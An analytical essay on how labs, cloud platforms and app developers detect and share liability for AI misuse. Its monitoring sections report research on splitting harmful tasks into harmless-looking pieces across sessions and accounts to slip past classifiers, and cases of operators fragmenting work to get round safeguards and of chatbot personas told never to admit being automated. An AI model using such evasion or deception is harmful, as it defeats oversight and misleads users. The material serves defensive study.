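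The two signals may also be correlated among wrongdoers, because careless criminals may trip both and skilled ones neither. If everyone the identity signal catches is also among the 90 that the classifier catches, requiring both signals finds 80 cases, compared with 72 if the signals were independent. But the identity signal then can't help find the ten that the classifier missed. With independent signals, reviewing accounts that tripped either one would find 98 of the 100 but would also produce about 60,000 false flags.

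The order of the checks also affects the cost. If verifying a customer's identity cost $1, verifying only accounts with a content flag would raise the cost per case from $160 to about $300. Verifying all million customers would raise it to about $14,000, not counting the loss of honest customers who left rather than verify. Anthropic does something like verifying only flagged accounts. When it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, it can require users to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail to do so.

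A lab can easily combine the signals for its direct customers. On Bedrock, AWS and the app developer would have to cooperate to reduce the number of reviews to 572.

The cost per case also depends heavily on how rare the misuse is. If only ten of the million accounts were misused, the classifier alone would cost about $22,200 per case. Detection is therefore especially expensive for the rarest and most serious crimes.

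### Tasks split into harmless-looking pieces

The example assumes that a classifier can judge each account by its contents, but someone who expects monitoring can break a harmful task into pieces that each look harmless.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, using a test built from dangerous questions that safety-trained models refused and weaker models got wrong. Filtering reduced 4,800 candidates to 50 biology questions. GPT-5 answered only about 1% of these when asked directly. When a weaker model split them into smaller questions, GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the smaller ones. The weaker model then combined the replies and got about half of the original questions right. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple choice, but checking requests one at a time clearly missed a lot.

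Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested how much it helps an attacker to split a harmful project into pieces and send each piece in a new session. They made 1,080 attempts across nine models and two projects, one of them a phishing kit, and counted an attempt as a success if it produced at least half of what the project needed. The success rate was 18.7% when they sent all the pieces in one message, 26% when they spread them over one conversation, and 37.4% when they sent each in a new session. The effect of splitting varied by model and was small for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

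For each user, their proposed detector keeps a checklist of components of known harmful projects. It checks off a component whenever a session produces one, and it flags the user once enough components of a project are checked off, even if hundreds of innocent sessions come in between. The checklist takes up much less space than the conversations would. The method works only if an expert has listed the components in advance and the attacker keeps using the same user ID.

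A company that can link one person's sessions has an advantage in detecting misuse. A lab or cloud platform can link sessions for its direct customers. When people use an app, its developer can link their sessions, and so can the lab if the developer includes a user identifier with each request.

The developer loses its advantage if the pieces come from different accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) found that an ordinary monitor caught attacks split this way only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of agent attack. The paper's own monitor groups similar requests from different accounts as they arrive. A language model examines a group only when enough suspicion has built up, so the monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

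In a test that hid attacks among 100 times as many honest conversations, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks at one setting while refusing 1.47% of honest conversations. An ordinary monitor that refused as many honest conversations caught 55% of attacks. To catch 85% of attacks, the new monitor had to refuse 4.3% of honest conversations, and the ordinary one 9%.

This is a real improvement, but detection would still be expensive. If 1.47% of the honest accounts in the example were flagged and a person reviewed each flagged account for $20, finding a case of misuse would cost about $4,500 with the new monitor and $5,400 with the ordinary one. The difference might be smaller in practice, because the example has about 10,000 honest accounts for every misused one, and the researchers found that their monitor's advantage narrowed as honest traffic grew.

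A monitor also has to raise the alarm in time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 monitors on about 6,200 transcripts, covering split tasks and attacks that hide instructions in the material an AI agent reads. On split tasks, the paper's proposed monitors scored a randomly chosen harmful transcript above a randomly chosen harmless one about 95% of the time.

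But all 17 were poor at timing their alarms. An alarm counted as timely if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attacker's goal, typically a span of ten messages. An earlier alarm interrupts someone who hasn't yet done anything wrong, and a later one comes too late to prevent harm such as data theft.

Monitoring a long conversation can also take a lot of computation. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after each new message would process 5,050 messages, counting repeats, by the 100th message. Keeping a short running record, like Isak and Dressman's checklist, avoids most of that rereading.

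### Who noticed first

Anthropic's September 2026 report gives some evidence from outside the laboratory. Anthropic says it found seven of the nine influence operations in the report through its own detections or investigations. The research project All Eyes on Wagner tipped Anthropic off about a pro-Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI tipped Anthropic off about fake grassroots posts in Kenya after OpenAI saw a repeat offender on its own service.

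Anthropic doesn't say what first exposed the operation against roughly 50 organisations. Its Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, worked in parallel on breaking into networks, developing malware and studying foreign governments' systems. They shared tools and infrastructure and kept target lists between sessions. A company could have used these common features to link sessions that otherwise looked unrelated, but only if it could see several of them. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues write that Anthropic pieced together evidence from separate sessions in an earlier espionage case. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reports about 30 targets in that case.

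Splitting up work also helped an Iranian operator building surveillance tools. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the operator divided the work into smaller sessions.

In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for risky virus research. From that lead, investigators found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't sell, and that used a zero-data-retention service to hide their requests. Flagging the request took little effort, but finding the platform required an investigation, and its operator regained access within days of being banned.

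In two other biology cases, the classifier allowed most of the work because the research could also lead to medicines. Anthropic banned those accounts for breaking its regional rules. Identity was easier to judge than purpose in these cases, but it's a crude test of misuse. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions, most of the about 35 research efforts it found were ordinary civilian science.

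The app developer can be the wrongdoer, as in the case of a network of more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks, its AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people who had been told that the service was fully human. Anthropic says the deception wasn't visible in any single exchange, because the instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app. The instructions did forbid the personas from ever admitting they were automated, which might have justified a closer look. The developer also disguised the apps during app store review.

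Anthropic doesn't credit a cloud platform or app developer with first noticing the misuse in any of these cases. That is weak evidence about how well they detect misuse, because Anthropic chose the cases from its own investigations. If AWS had suspended a customer for misuse that Anthropic never saw, that case wouldn't have been included.

### The cheapest detector for each kind of misuse

These judgements combine the research, Anthropic's cases and what each company can see. None of them rests on measured costs.

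| Kind of misuse | Who can probably detect it most cheaply | What that company has |
|---|---|---|
| One plainly harmful request | Whoever runs the model, ideally with the lab's classifier | The text, which is enough |
| A request that is harmful only in context | An honest app developer | The user's job and purpose |
| A task split over one person's sessions | The lab or cloud platform for a direct customer; the developer for an app's user | A stable user ID |
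| A task split over accounts at one provider | Whoever runs the model | Text from all the accounts |
| Use by a barred customer | Whoever opened the account, or whoever runs the model if a relay is involved | Ownership records, or links between accounts |
| Use of a stolen account | The account's real owner | Knowledge of its own work |
| A deceptive app | Whoever runs the model, with complaints from the app's users | The developer's instructions and traffic |
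| An operation spread over several providers | No company by itself | Only part of the evidence |

The owner of a stolen account is often best placed to notice the misuse, as in Microsoft's Storm-2139 case. Anthropic describes a hacktivist who worked for a month using only stolen API keys, rotating between them so that the requests blended in with those of the owners.

Sharing information can make an operation spread over several providers much easier to detect. Suppose five platforms serve the same million customers, and each of the 100 wrongdoers divides its work among all five. Each platform now sees so little of the operation that its classifier catches a wrongdoer only 20% of the time. The classifier still wrongly flags 1% of honest customers.

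If the platforms work separately, they review about 50,000 flags for $1 million. Between them, they flag 67 of the wrongdoers, at about $14,900 each. Even that assumes a reviewer can recognise misuse from a fifth of the evidence.

If the platforms compare flags and review only customers flagged by at least two of them, they review 26 wrongdoers and about 980 honest customers. The cost falls to about $770 per wrongdoer caught, but 74 of the 100 wrongdoers escape. Several platforms' classifiers would also probably flag honest customers like the security tester, which would raise the cost again.

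Pooling the text itself could find more wrongdoers, because a classifier could examine the whole operation at once. But five companies would then be sharing their customers' prompts, which many customers have paid to avoid. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) suggests a compromise modelled on the groups through which financial companies share signs of fraud. AI providers would voluntarily share indicators of unusual activity without exposing proprietary data.

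Even then, the platforms have to know that the five accounts belong to the same customer. A wrongdoer who gives each platform a different name and payment card would look like five people with at most one flag each. The comparison would miss all five accounts unless the platforms shared something harder to change, such as the network addresses or tools behind the accounts.

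## What an AI version of merchant monitoring would need

A lab could in principle monitor the cloud platforms, aggregators and app developers that sell its models much as Visa monitors acquirers. It would measure the ratio of misuse to use at each seller and penalise those whose ratio is too high. Parts of such a system already exist, but this ratio would be much harder to trust than Visa's.

### The card tools and their AI counterparts

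The simplest misuse ratio is an intermediary's confirmed violations divided by its requests. Anthropic seems to use something similar for children's products.

Unlike a card sale, a request isn't a natural unit to count, because the number of requests per task varies between apps. Suppose one task in 10,000 is a violation, and each bad task counts once. A chat app that sends one request per task has 100 violations per million requests. A coding agent that sends 200 requests per task has 0.5 per million, although its users behave no better. A developer could also lower its ratio by splitting the same work into more requests. Dividing by the amount spent instead would make that expensive, but it would make apps that use cheap models look worse.

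Violations also vary more in severity than card disputes do. Visa can count a $40 dispute and a $60 dispute equally without much harm, but a lab can't treat a spam email and an attempt to make a pathogen as equal. It would need to use a ratio for routine violations and investigate every grave one.

OpenAI already has graded penalties for developers and their users, from delayed answers to loss of access. Penalising a cloud platform is harder, because Anthropic can't credibly threaten to stop selling through two companies that bring in nearly half its sales. Anthropic could instead tie part of the platform's cut to how well it enforces the rules. Losing one cent per dollar on $1 billion of sales would cost a platform $10 million. The contract would have to stop the platform from passing the loss on to its customers, the way Nuvei passed on its Visa fine.

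Labs choose their cloud platforms and authorise some resellers, which is a partial form of registration. A public register would help honest buyers avoid relays. Labs could also copy the card networks' rule that one payment facilitator can't serve another. An aggregator then couldn't sell to a second aggregator whose customers it doesn't know.

A reserve could be a refundable deposit that a customer loses if the lab bans the account. One reseller network held more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, so a $50 deposit on each would have put more than $1 million at risk. Losing that money would hurt the network far more than having to open new accounts. But the deposit wouldn't deter criminals who pay with stolen cards, it would put off some students, and $50 wouldn't compensate many victims.

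| Card-network tool | AI counterpart | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and dispute ratio | Violations relative to use | Labs refer to violation rates for some developers, but there seems to be no shared measure |
| Thresholds | A level at which penalties begin | Labs have them but keep the numbers private |
| Graded penalties | Warnings, delays, fees, suspension | In use for developers and users; no known fees for cloud platforms |
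| Registration | A list of approved resellers and limits on further resale | Partial |
| Reserve | A deposit lost after a ban | Apparently not built |
| Audits | Checks on how an intermediary handles flags | Anthropic says it audits developers of children's products; no known equivalent for AWS's reviewers |
| List of terminated merchants | A list of terminated customers that every seller checks | Apparently not built, though labs share some threat information |

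### Why looking less improves the ratio

When a cardholder disputes a payment, their bank, which has no stake in the merchant's record, reports the dispute. Victims of AI misuse rarely know which model the wrongdoer used, so most known cases come from whoever monitors the traffic. If an app developer buys directly from the lab, the lab monitors the traffic, and the developer can't easily hide its violations. On Bedrock, AWS would do the monitoring, so it would be collecting evidence that counts against itself.

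Suppose two cloud platforms each handle 100 million requests a month, of which 1,000 are misuse. The careful platform finds 800 cases and reports 8 per million requests, while the careless one finds 100 and reports 1 per million. If the limit were 5 per million, the lab would penalise the careful platform but not the careless one. The careful platform's cheapest way to comply would be to dismiss some reviewers so that it found fewer cases. Even if it halved the misuse on its service and found 400 of the remaining 500 cases, its reported rate would still be four times its rival's.

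The lab could correct for this by opening ordinary-looking accounts on each platform, sending test requests that clearly break the rules, and counting how many the platform catches. Suppose the careless platform catches 20 of 200 tests, or 10%. If it catches real misuse at the same rate, its 100 reported cases imply about 1,000 actual ones, with a range of roughly 670 to 1,500 after allowing for chance. If the careful platform catches 160 of its 200 tests, its 800 reports imply about 940 to 1,080 actual cases. The lab can then see that the two platforms have similar amounts of misuse but very different monitoring.

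A platform could pass this test by flagging nearly everything, so the lab should also plant innocent requests that look alarming, such as a toxicology student's homework. The lab should then check what the platform does after flagging a request, since Nuvei's staff recognised Reimage as a scam but kept processing its payments.

A serious weakness of planted tests is that real wrongdoers are often harder to catch than a lab's imitation of them. When they are, the corrected figure is still too low. Imitating a campaign spread over 50 accounts and several weeks takes far more work than sending 200 bad prompts. Platforms may also learn to recognise the tests, as counterfeit sellers did when they began turning away suspected test purchases.

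An outside auditor could read real traffic, but a random sample of requests would contain too few violations to be useful. At 10 violations per million, a sample of 100,000 requests would contain one on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. The auditor would learn more by rereading flags that the platform dismissed. If the platform closed 5,000 flags as false alarms and the auditor finds 15 mistakes in a random 300, the platform probably dismissed about 250 real cases. This check would reveal poor reviewing but not violations that the classifier never flagged. Where a customer keeps its own transcripts, as with Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the auditor would also need the customer's permission to read them.

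Victim reports are the closest equivalent to a chargeback. They work best when the victim can see the product, as parents could with FoloToy's bear. Someone who receives an AI-written scam email sees only the email, not the product used to write it. AWS could search stored outputs for the email's text, but only within 30 days and only for models whose outputs it keeps, and few victims would know to ask.

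The lab could also sample the traffic itself, but that would bring back the objection that made Anthropic retreat in September. It would be better if the lab supplied the classifier and the platform ran it and sent back only the totals. The platform then couldn't lower its ratio by choosing a weaker classifier, and planted tests would show whether it had turned the lab's classifier off. This combination seems the most practical for Bedrock, because no one at Anthropic would have to read a customer's text.

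The lab should also penalise only the misuse that outsiders discover before the platform does. If outsiders discover 5% of whatever each platform misses, they will find 10 of the careful platform's 200 missed cases and 45 of the careless platform's 900. The careless platform now has the worse score, and both can improve their scores by looking harder. These numbers are small enough for luck to matter, so a lab would need to add up several months of results before charging anyone.

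### One incident in 2,000 requests

Small numbers make incident ratios unreliable even when every count is accurate. By ratio alone, an app developer with one incident in 2,000 requests (500 per million) is 500 times worse than a cloud platform with 10,000 incidents in 10 billion requests (1 per million).

But a single incident is very weak evidence about the developer's long-run rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 2,800 per million, whereas the platform's is almost certainly within a few per cent of 1 per million. Suppose 10,000 small developers each send 2,000 requests a month and all have the same true rate of 10 per million. About 200 of them would have at least one incident in any month, and each would show a ratio of 500 per million or more. A lab that suspended everyone above 100 per million would suspend those 200 by chance, though their true rate is the same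 as everyone else's.

A limit based only on the number of incidents has the opposite bias, against large companies. The table compares a limit of 100 incidents per million, a limit of 20 incidents a month, and a rule that applies only when an intermediary exceeds both.

| Intermediary | Requests | Incidents | Per million | Ratio only | Count only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small app | 2,000 | 1 | 500 | Penalised | Passes | Passes |
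| Large cloud platform | 10 billion | 10,000 | 1 | Passes | Penalised | Passes |
| Careless aggregator | 1 million | 400 | 400 | Penalised | Penalised | Penalised |

The combined rule picks out the aggregator, the only one with both a high rate and enough incidents to be confident in that rate. The aggregator could try Nuvei's trick and spread its traffic over 25 accounts with 16 incidents each, so the lab would have to combine the data from all accounts with the same owner.

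Even if the cloud platform passes the combined rule, its 10,000 incidents probably do more harm than the aggregator's 400. AWS or Google should have to deal with each incident it finds, however low its ratio is. Small apps need a different safeguard. A lab could measure them over a year instead of a month, or include them in the ratio of the platform that signed them up, as Visa does with an acquirer's merchants. Neither would help with a small app built to do one terrible thing, which is another reason to investigate grave incidents individually.

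### Sharing evidence between companies

Even an accurate ratio for each intermediary wouldn't expose an operation spread over several of them. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI therefore recommended sharing intelligence across labs, cloud platforms and aggregators. It called for "effective information-sharing, spanning the U.S. government, private industry, and allied nations", according to MeriTalk. But the agencies didn't say who should organise the sharing or what legal protection the companies would need, as SecureWorld notes.

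The obvious candidate is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the three big cloud companies are already included. They can share information on weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and dangerous capabilities. For example, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes.

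The Forum's information-sharing agreement is useful, but it is much narrower than a list like Mastercard's MATCH. It concentrates on the gravest risks, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, so an ordinary romance scam would probably fall outside it. The Forum reasonably argues that broader sharing would overwhelm recipients with low-value reports. The larger gap is that aggregators and small app developers aren't members, although the Forum plans to try sharing with other companies, starting with labs.

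Even the Forum's members have limited their cooperation. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three labs had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. But the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, later told Congress that competition law had made members careful even about discussing how to identify distillation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes him as saying that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

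Their caution is understandable, because if competing companies agree to refuse the same customer, a court may treat the agreement as an illegal boycott. It is safer for companies to share facts and decide separately, but the legal boundary is unclear. In late 2024, American regulators withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and Just Security points out that asking them to approve a specific plan can take months. That is slow compared with a relay, which can replace its accounts in days.

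In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from certain antitrust and liability claims when they share cybersecurity information, but these protections expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews them. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that industry groups want an extension to 2035. One security executive told Alger (2026), in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*, that some organisations stopped sharing altogether when the law briefly lapsed in 2025. The act would probably cover a warning about stolen API keys, but it has little bearing on a warning about a fake news site.

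In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two House members introduced an AI bill that would protect companies that share information about specified dangers. These include biological and cyber weapons, threats to critical infrastructure, and distillation by companies in countries such as China if it seriously threatens national security. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address those dangers. Just Security supports the bill, and its writers' organisation advised the sponsors. The bill would not protect companies that share a list of ordinary fraudsters.

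The same bill would also protect labs that coordinate to delay a model, which is far more controversial. A September lawsuit accuses four AI companies of illegally agreeing to slow development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration used that term for the companies' request for a broad exemption. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption for coordinated slowdowns, but many wanted guidance from regulators. Permission to share evidence of fraud is a much smaller request, and Congress or the regulators could handle it separately.

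Privacy limits what companies can put in a shared warning. A think tank cited by Just Security says useful evidence includes account details, network addresses, patterns of use and hashed prompts. Hashed prompts let two companies find a reused attack script without exchanging the text, but changing one word defeats the match. Network addresses and payment details catch more, but they can identify people, and several innocent customers may share an address. European data protection law can allow sharing to prevent fraud, but a company would have to show that it needed to share each kind of data and had considered the customer's interests. It would struggle to justify sharing whole conversations on the basis of a single classifier flag.

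### Customers on the list by mistake

When sellers share a list of terminated customers, one company's mistake can cut a customer off from all of them. If five platforms together terminate 1,000 accounts a month and 2% of those terminations are errors, 20 honest customers lose access each month. Without a shared list, they can go to another platform, but if every seller follows one, about 240 honest customers a year may have no authorised seller to buy from, and some will turn to a relay.

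The mistakes would also be more likely to affect customers whose ordinary use resembles distillation. eSecurity Planet warns that large companies' legitimate AI workloads can produce some of the same signals. A start-up that tests models by sending them thousands of similar questions could look like a lab collecting training data. Because the signals overlap, they are a poor basis for listing a customer, though they can reasonably prompt a closer look.

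A listed customer needs to know which company made the entry and why, and to see at least a sample of the requests involved, as in AWS's abuse reports. Someone who didn't make the original decision should hear the appeal within a fixed time, and if it succeeds, every company that received the entry has to be told. A company that makes a careless entry should also face a penalty. Otherwise it will have a reason to over-report, just as copyright law gives websites a reason to remove too much.

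Entries should also state what the customer did and how strong the evidence is. MATCH can include bankrupt businesses alongside fraudulent ones, and an AI list could repeat that error by mixing attackers with people Anthropic barred only because of where they live. A lab with different regional rules may have no reason to refuse people in the second group.

Appeals take time, and a fraudster can use that time to open accounts elsewhere. For ordinary misuse, the platform could suspend the customer at once and allow two weeks for an objection before adding the customer to a shared list. For an attempted attack on a hospital, it should warn others immediately and mark the entry as provisional.

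The September advisory also recommends that labs quietly worsen their answers to accounts they suspect of distillation, without telling the account holder, because a distiller who knew would switch accounts. That reasoning is sound for real distillers, but an honest company that was wrongly suspected would pay full price for bad answers and might build them into its products. SecureWorld points out that heavy users may now wonder whether this is happening to them. A lab that uses the tactic should at least have a second person review each case soon afterwards, since the customer won't know to appeal.

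### When the cloud platform has a stake in the result

Card networks don't usually sign up shops themselves, so they have little reason to want a particular acquirer to fail. Labs have closer ties to cloud platforms. Amazon and Google sell Claude, invest in Anthropic and compete with it. An FTC staff report (2025) covers partnerships between large cloud companies and AI developers.

As a seller, a platform has a reason to be lenient. If it keeps 16 cents of each dollar, a customer spending $10 million a year on Claude brings it about $1.6 million before costs. As an investor, it gains from Anthropic's growth but loses if a scandal damages the company, so its stake could make it more lenient or stricter. As a competitor, it could police Claude's customers more strictly than its own model's customers, in the hope that some Claude customers switch. It might also learn from misuse reviews which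 Claude features Anthropic's best customers rely on.

Anthropic isn't a neutral judge of the platforms that resell its models. It keeps the whole price when a customer buys directly, so a harsh score for Bedrock might bring it more profitable sales. But it also depends on Amazon and Google, and may hesitate to give either company a score that triggers a penalty. An outside auditor could calculate the scores and tell each lab only about its own models. A lab that audited an aggregator itself might see how much its competitors were selling.

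Planted tests can reveal favouritism too. The auditor could send the same 200 requests, all forbidden by both companies' rules, to Claude and to the platform's own model. If the platform caught 160 of those sent to Claude and 80 of those sent to its own model, it would have to explain the difference.

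## How liability could be split between lab, cloud and app developer

A lab could cut the commission of a cloud platform that fails too many planted tests, but none of that money would reach someone who lost their savings to an AI-written scam. If nobody can find the scammer, the victim can recover money only from a company in the supply chain. In late 2026 that is hard, because the companies' contracts pass the cost of misuse down to the customer and the EU's new law on compensation for defective software doesn't cover lost savings.

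### Where the contracts send the bill

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. Anthropic's commercial terms require a business customer to indemnify Anthropic against outsiders' claims over anything the customer or its users submit, and over use that breaks the usage policy. Anthropic indemnifies the customer only against intellectual property claims, such as a claim that Claude's output copied someone's book.

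Apart from these indemnities, neither side can owe the other more than the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose an app developer pays Anthropic $60,000 a year, and one of the app's users runs a scam that costs victims $2 million. If the victims win that sum from Anthropic, Anthropic can bill the developer for all of it. If they win it from the developer, and the developer makes a claim against Anthropic over its safeguards, the developer can recover at most $60,000, and the contract's other exclusions may reduce that amount.

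A developer that buys Claude through Bedrock gives two indemnities. The first is in Anthropic's terms, which apply because AWS lists Anthropic as the seller. The second, in AWS's own customer agreement, is broader. It covers third-party claims over any use of AWS by the developer or its users, whether or not anyone broke a rule, and the developer must also pay for the time AWS staff spend answering subpoenas about those claims.

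OpenAI's May 2025 agreement required customers to indemnify the company for claims about their applications, their content and any use that broke the agreement. According to ConductAtlas, a newer agreement took effect in January 2026. A version that the US government approved for its own buyers in April 2026 still made the customer responsible for everything its app's users did (OpenAI, 2026).

The companies offer more protection against copyright claims, provided customers use the required safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, a customer loses its copyright indemnity if it or its users disabled or ignored the relevant filters and safety features. AWS sets a similar condition for its uncapped copyright indemnity. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires customers with adjustable safety systems to put specified safeguards in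 place first. These terms act as private safe harbours, in which the customer runs the checks and the supplier takes most of the remaining risk. None of these contracts offers a similar arrangement for misuse, although a lab could promise to cover a developer that sent user identifiers and answered every warning on time.

The cloud companies mostly limit even this protection to their own products. Google Cloud's list of covered models includes Gemini but not Claude, and ConductAtlas (2026) recorded that the services AWS added to its list in August were also its own. Microsoft, however, applies its copyright commitment to Anthropic's models inside products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Studio, though SAMexpert reports that Microsoft quietly dropped Copilot Studio from the commitment in June.

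Some labs have also kept the right to enforce their rules directly against the platform's customers. Microsoft's *Model specific terms* give xAI and Meta this right over customers who use their models in Foundry, so those labs can act even if Microsoft is lenient.

These arrangements only divide the costs between the companies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a contract between a lab and a developer doesn't decide what either owes the person harmed.

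### What a victim can claim in Europe

The EU AI Act divides duties among companies that provide general-purpose models, provide AI systems, or deploy those systems. A lab must document its model for the developers who build on it, and makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a developer that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose, such as by turning a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants, takes over as its provider. The original provider then has to help the developer comply.

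A cloud platform that resells a model unchanged doesn't clearly fit any of these roles. The Act has separate duties for distributors, but mainly for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the law won't take full effect until 2028. Even then, regulators will enforce it with fines, which don't go to victims.

Under the new Product Liability Directive, victims can claim compensation for harm caused by defective software, including AI, without proving fault. EU countries must apply these rules from December 9, 2026. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries but not for lost money, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. Makers of defective components are liable too, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), so a lab may have to pay for harm caused by a faulty model inside someone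 else's app. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and no contract can remove that right.

A criminal's misuse of a model doesn't by itself make the model defective. But a court might find it defective if a safety filter stopped working and the company running it never fixed the fault. In that case, the criminal's part in the harm wouldn't reduce what the company owes the victim. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, adds that a maker can be liable for failing to supply security updates while it still controls the software. Labs and cloud platforms keep that control for as long as they run the model.

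The exclusion of lost money matters more for misuse. Parents could claim if a chatbot toy's advice led to a child's injury, but victims of an AI-written scam couldn't use the directive to recover their savings. Some victims will also have to wait, because they generally can't use a directive directly against a private company until national law includes it. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government still hadn't sent its bill to parliament.

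The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps this left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the value chain.

A cloud platform may have a defence under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. A company that stores information for its users isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. It doesn't lose this protection merely by choosing to search for such content, so the EU rule avoids the problem Prodigy faced. But lawmakers wrote the rule for content that users supply. A model's answer comes partly from whoever runs the model, so the protection may not cover it.

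### What a victim can claim in the United States

The main American laws on frontier AI apply to labs, not resellers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and imposes its heaviest duties only on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, also regulate large developers of frontier models. Amazon could fall under such laws for a model it trains itself, but not for reselling Claude. SB 53 also does little for someone harmed by misuse, because only the state's attorney general can seek its penalties.

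The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed under it to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Google also runs a cloud platform, but its cloud competitors Amazon and Microsoft aren't on the list.

Most victims would therefore have to sue for negligence. They would need to show that a company owed them a duty of care, breached it, and so caused their loss. The company will argue that a criminal caused the loss. Courts are less likely to accept that defense when the crime was foreseeable, as it would be if a platform had ignored several flags on the same account.

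Another problem with suing a lab over a defective product is that American courts usually don't hold the maker of a sound component liable when another company builds it into a dangerous product. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) observes that this doctrine depends on being able to separate the component from the finished product. That is easy with a car's brake pads but harder with a chatbot, because the lab's model writes every sentence by following the developer's instructions.

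Section 230, the immunity for what other people post, probably won't protect a lab. It doesn't cover content that a company helped create, and a lab's model generates the answers. It is more likely to protect a website where users post text they generated elsewhere. A cloud platform running another company's model falls somewhere between the two.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court made it harder to sue a company for helping a wrongdoer. Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack in Istanbul had sued Twitter, Google and Facebook because the group had used their services. The Court unanimously rejected the claim. It reasoned that the companies had offered the group the same services as everyone else, and that failing to remove it was not the conscious, culpable participation that aiding and abetting requires.

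*Cox v. Sony*, decided in March 2026, further limited internet providers' liability for their customers' copyright infringement. Cox cut off only 32 customers for infringement in two years, despite receiving at least 163,148 notices about it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion, but the Supreme Court reversed the finding of liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that contributory liability now requires intent, shown by either encouraging infringement or offering a service tailored to it.

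If courts applied that test to AI misuse, the developer of an app built to undress people in photographs could still be liable, but AWS, which runs Bedrock, almost certainly wouldn't be, even if it had ignored many warnings. Neither case extends the test to AI misuse, since *Cox* concerns copyright and *Taamneh* concerns a terrorism statute. A state court could still find a platform negligent.

*Cox* also shows how a safe harbour can lose its purpose. Congress had protected internet providers that terminate repeat infringers' accounts. The Court held that this law gives providers a defence and doesn't make them liable for missing its conditions, as JD Supra's *ISPs Off the Hook* reports. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but would have kept liability for aiding and abetting. She warned that the majority's narrow rule could undercut the incentives Congress had created, according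 to Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability*. Her objection is sound, because a provider that isn't liable in the first place has little to gain from meeting a safe harbour's conditions.

*Law at the Speed of AI* treats a California lawsuit against OpenAI, *People v. OpenAI Foundation*, as a test of whether existing laws written for human conduct can deal with breaches by a company's models and agents.

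### Two companies that can each reduce the risk

Few of these laws were designed for a supply chain, so a legislature could still choose among several rules. Suppose misuse of a model has a 10% chance of causing a $1,000 loss. The lab and the cloud platform can each spend $30 to reduce that chance, the lab on a better classifier and the platform on reviewing flags. Each measure cuts the chance by four percentage points, whatever the other company does.

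If neither company acts, the expected loss is $100. If one acts, it spends $30 on the measure and the expected loss falls to $60, for a total of $90. If both act, they spend $60 and the expected loss falls to $20, for a total of $80. Both should therefore act, but only some liability rules give them a reason to.

| Rule | Who spends the $30 | Expected total cost | Who bears the losses that still occur |
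|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Neither | $100 | Victims |
| All on the lab | Lab | $90 | Lab |
| All on the platform, as the company nearer the user | Platform | $90 | Platform |
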